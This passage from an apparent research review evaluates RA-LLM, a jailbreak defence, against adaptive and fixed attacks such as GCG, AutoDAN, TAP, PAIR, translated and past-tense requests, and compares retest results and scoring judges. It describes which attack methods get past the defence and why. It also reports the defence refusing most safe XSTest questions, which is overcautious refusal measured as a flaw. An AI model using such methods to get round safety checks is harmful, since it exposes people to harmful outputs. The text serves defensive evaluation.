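Cao and colleagues note that the attack success rate with RA-LLM was lower with repetition than without. This mostly reflects a weaker attack, since repetition cut the success rate on the undefended model by more than half. RA-LLM did about as well as before. The 18% looks worse, but if the test used 100 prompts, as the round percentages suggest, it is six successes out of 34, with a 95% interval of 8% to 34%.

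Repeating the suffix was not a promising way to beat RA-LLM, which damages the suffix but almost never removes all of it. Extra copies help little because each has less than a 0.1% chance of keeping all 20 tokens. A harder test would have used repeated text that still worked well on the undefended model.

For the second test, Cao and colleagues ran AutoDAN and TAP directly against the defended model. Neither method produced a working prompt, so the attack success rate was 0%.

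AutoDAN and TAP both did better against RA-LLM when they were not adapted to the defence, on Vicuna and on Guanaco. On Guanaco, the non-adaptive AutoDAN prompts got past RA-LLM 16.7% of the time and the TAP prompts 12.7%. The adaptive search therefore failed to find prompts that beat RA-LLM, even though such prompts exist.

Cao and colleagues suggest that both methods failed because they depend on signs that a prompt is getting closer to working. RA-LLM returns the same apology whenever it blocks a prompt, so a near miss gives the search no more guidance than a hopeless attempt. The 0% probably reflects this lack of feedback more than how hard RA-LLM is to beat.

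The third test adapted GCG, which needs gradients that RA-LLM's random deletions do not provide. Cao and colleagues considered including RA-LLM's verdict in what GCG optimises, but each step would have needed about 20 times as much computation. They tried a version that needed less computation, running GCG on Vicuna with a random 30% of the prompt tokens removed. The loss, which GCG is designed to reduce, stayed near its starting value, and the search never converged.

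One of their explanations is that GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss after each step, but the next random deletion can change that loss unpredictably. A search with a larger budget could average out some of this noise. They also argue that a suffix that survives deletion is harder to find, which would be a real strength of the defence, but the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

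A search for attacks can prove that a defence has a weakness but not that it has none, because a different method or a larger budget might find one. Tests on fixed attack prompts have a similar limit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *TeleAI-Safety* that defences often suit particular kinds of attack and remain weak against others.

### A wider range of attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested RA-LLM in February 2025 as one of 16 defences in AISafetyLab. They ran 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They judged the replies with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content.

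Chen and colleagues at China Telecom's AI institute and several universities published a larger comparison in December 2025, covering 19 attacks, 29 defences and 342 requests. Their tests of defences again used Vicuna-7B. The table shows selected results on Vicuna from all three groups. Each cell gives the ASR without a defence, then with RA-LLM.

| Attack | Cao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
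|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.7% → 10.7% | 82% → 6% | 58% → 2% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 92% → 30% | 50% → 15% |
| TAP | 98.0% → 16.0% | 76% → 22% | 25% → 9% |
| PAIR (a model rewords the request) | not tested | 64% → 24% | 74% → 3% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied human-written templates) | not tested | 88% → 0% | 72% → 8% |
| LAA (a template plus a searched suffix) | not tested | 80% → 2% | 72% → 52% |
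| Translation into less common languages | not tested | 36% → 32% | 25% → 18% |
| Rewording in the past tense | not tested | not tested | 54% → 35% |
| Average of all attacks in the study | not applicable | 61.2% → 11.8% | 51% → 13% |

The GCG result held up well in both retests, where at most 6% of attacks succeeded. GPTFuzzer is the closest match to the handcrafted prompts, because it starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and varies them automatically. None of its 50 attacks succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' test, and 8% did in Chen and colleagues'. The original handcrafted test used only five texts, so these results are useful evidence that RA-LLM also works on others.

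RA-LLM was still weak against AutoDAN, which succeeded 15 times out of 50 (30%) in Zhang and colleagues' test. The 95% interval is 19% to 44%, so this result is compatible with the 42.0% that Cao and colleagues measured.

RA-LLM had a different weakness against translated requests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it reduced the number of successful attacks only from 18 to 16. RA-LLM relies on the model's own refusals, but safety training tends to cover less common languages poorly, so the model refuses few of these requests, and deleting words does not make a refusal more likely. Requests reworded as questions about the past probably succeed for a similar reason. RA-LLM left the ASR of that attack at 35%, the lowest of any defence, and the other 28 left it between 36% and 54%.

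The two retests got very different results for LAA, which both groups took from the same 2024 paper. RA-LLM almost eliminated it in one study but stopped little more than a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A perplexity filter showed the same split, with an ASR of 0% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 63% in Chen and colleagues'. This suggests that the gap has more to do with differences in the two groups' LAA prompts, perhaps in how readable they were, than with how each group implemented RA-LLM.

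RA-LLM ranked well in both comparisons. Its average attack success rate was the third lowest of 16 in Zhang and colleagues' study. In Chen and colleagues' study, its simple average over the 19 attacks was the lowest of 29, at 12.7%. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusals, was next at 14.8%. SmoothLLM, the defense most similar to RA-LLM, averaged 43.5% in the first study and about 23% in the second.

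However, Chen and colleagues' tables for the 29 defences report only the attack success rate. A defence that refused every prompt would rank first, so the ranking does not show whether RA-LLM would be usable. Their documented procedure also runs saved attack prompts through each defence, so it does not test attacks adapted to RA-LLM.

Vicuna is a 2023 model, and the results might differ on newer models. Chen and colleagues tested several newer models without added defences and found that GCG succeeded 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 58% on Vicuna. RA-LLM would therefore have few GCG attacks to stop on those two models. Readable attacks such as PAIR's would be a more useful test, because PAIR still succeeded 62% of the time on the Llama model and 58% on the Qwen model. RA-LLM might do better than it did on Vicuna if a newer model refuses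 plain requests more reliably, but neither retest measured this.

### Safe questions that sound dangerous

Zhang and colleagues also ran every defence on the safe questions in XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote. One question asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table compares RA-LLM with some of the other defences.

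| Defence | Average ASR, 13 attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard (a classifier that screens prompts) | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Goal prioritisation (an instruction to put safety first) | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| RA-LLM | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| Self-evaluation (a model judges the reply) | 12.9% | 29.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 22.0% |

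RA-LLM refused 233 of the 250 safe questions in XSTest, compared with 13 for Vicuna alone. AutoDAN, one of the attacks RA-LLM was meant to stop, succeeded 30% of the time, so RA-LLM blocked at most 70% of those attempts. It therefore refused the safe questions at a higher rate than it blocked AutoDAN.

Several other defences achieved a similar ASR with far fewer false refusals. Prompt Guard, goal prioritisation and self-evaluation all look much better than RA-LLM here, although Prompt Guard's perfect score was not repeated in Chen and colleagues' tests, where its ASR averaged about 22%.

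On MS MARCO's Bing queries, by contrast, RA-LLM had refused only two of 150 questions on Vicuna. The type of question is probably the main reason for the gap, although the published tests do not isolate it. Losing the word "Python" leaves a question about killing, whereas few Bing queries can become alarming by losing words. Short prompts make the problem worse because their harmless meaning often depends on a single word. Search queries are short too, however, so length can't explain the gap by itself.

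RA-LLM's low threshold can make it block nearly all questions even when the model refuses only a moderate share of the shortened copies. If Vicuna refused 38% of the copies of every question, RA-LLM would block about 93% of the questions with its default 20 trials and five refusals needed, close to the measured rate. Requiring refusals on a majority of the 20 copies would reduce that to about 9%. SmoothLLM's majority vote probably explains part of both its lower false-refusal rate and its higher attack success rate.

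The settings might also have differed. Zhang and colleagues do not state the dropping ratio, threshold or number of trials they used for RA-LLM. If their version blocked a prompt after one refusal in 20 trials, Vicuna would have needed to refuse only about 12% of the copies to produce the same result. This explanation is conjecture, as is a fault in their reimplementation.

A change of model is a weaker explanation. Cao and colleagues used Vicuna 1.3 for the GCG tests, while Zhang and colleagues used Vicuna 1.5. Vicuna 1.5 answered nearly all the XSTest questions when given them in full, so it was not generally overcautious, though it may have reacted differently to incomplete questions. Mia and colleagues got an equally poor XSTest result on two models, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one version of Vicuna. But they may have used the same software, so their result does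 not rule out unusual settings or a fault in the code.

Running one implementation on both sets of questions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions. Until then, neither 1.3% nor 93.2% reliably predicts how often a real chatbot would refuse. Ordinary users ask fewer alarming-sounding questions than XSTest contains, but people who ask about medicines, computer security or pest control would probably be refused more often than the Bing test suggests.

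### How much the judge matters

The retests also show how much an attack success rate (ASR) depends on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues gave replies from undefended Vicuna to 19 automatic judges. Some look for fixed phrases, and others are language models that assess the content. The table shows the ASR according to seven of the 19 judges.

| Judge | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
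|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 0% | 59% | 49% |
| RADAR (several models debate) | 11% | 2% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 97% | 50% |
| HarmBench classifier | 67% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% | 94% | 50% |
| Pattern matching | 93% | 84% | 50% |
| ShieldLM (a model trained to judge safety) | 95% | 96% | 50% |

GCG's measured success rate on the same model ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the scoring method. The two phrase-matching methods gave results near opposite ends of that range because they define success differently. As Zhang and colleagues define them in AISafetyLab, prefix matching counts a success only if the reply begins with the attacker's target phrase, so it misses replies that comply in other words. Pattern matching counts any reply as a success unless it contains a known refusal phrase.

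Cao and colleagues' scoring is closest to pattern matching, so it probably overstates how many GCG attacks produced harmful answers, both with and without RA-LLM. If GPT-5 and pattern matching disagreed to the same extent about attacks that got past the defence, GPT-5 would count only about ten of the 16 GCG successes on Vicuna. Llama Guard 3, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests, also gave one of the highest GCG scores.

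Model judges can also overcount successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many replies counted as successes for DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, were only stories or repetitions of the question. An attack success rate of 40% for DeepInception can therefore include many replies that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

Differences between judges also complicate Chen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison. Their figures without a defence match the averages over all 19 judges, but they do not say which judge scored the defence tests. If they used a single strict judge for those tests, part of the apparent drop from 58% to 2% for GCG would come from the stricter scoring. The ranking of defences is more reliable, provided that the same judge scored all 29.

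The near-perfect agreement on AutoDAN is odd. Under ShieldGemma, another of the 19 judges, the ASR was 9% or less for 17 of the other 18 attacks but 50% for AutoDAN. This pattern could come from how the study generated or stored the AutoDAN replies, so the fall from 50% to 15% is weaker evidence of an improvement over Cao and colleagues' 42.0% than it appears.
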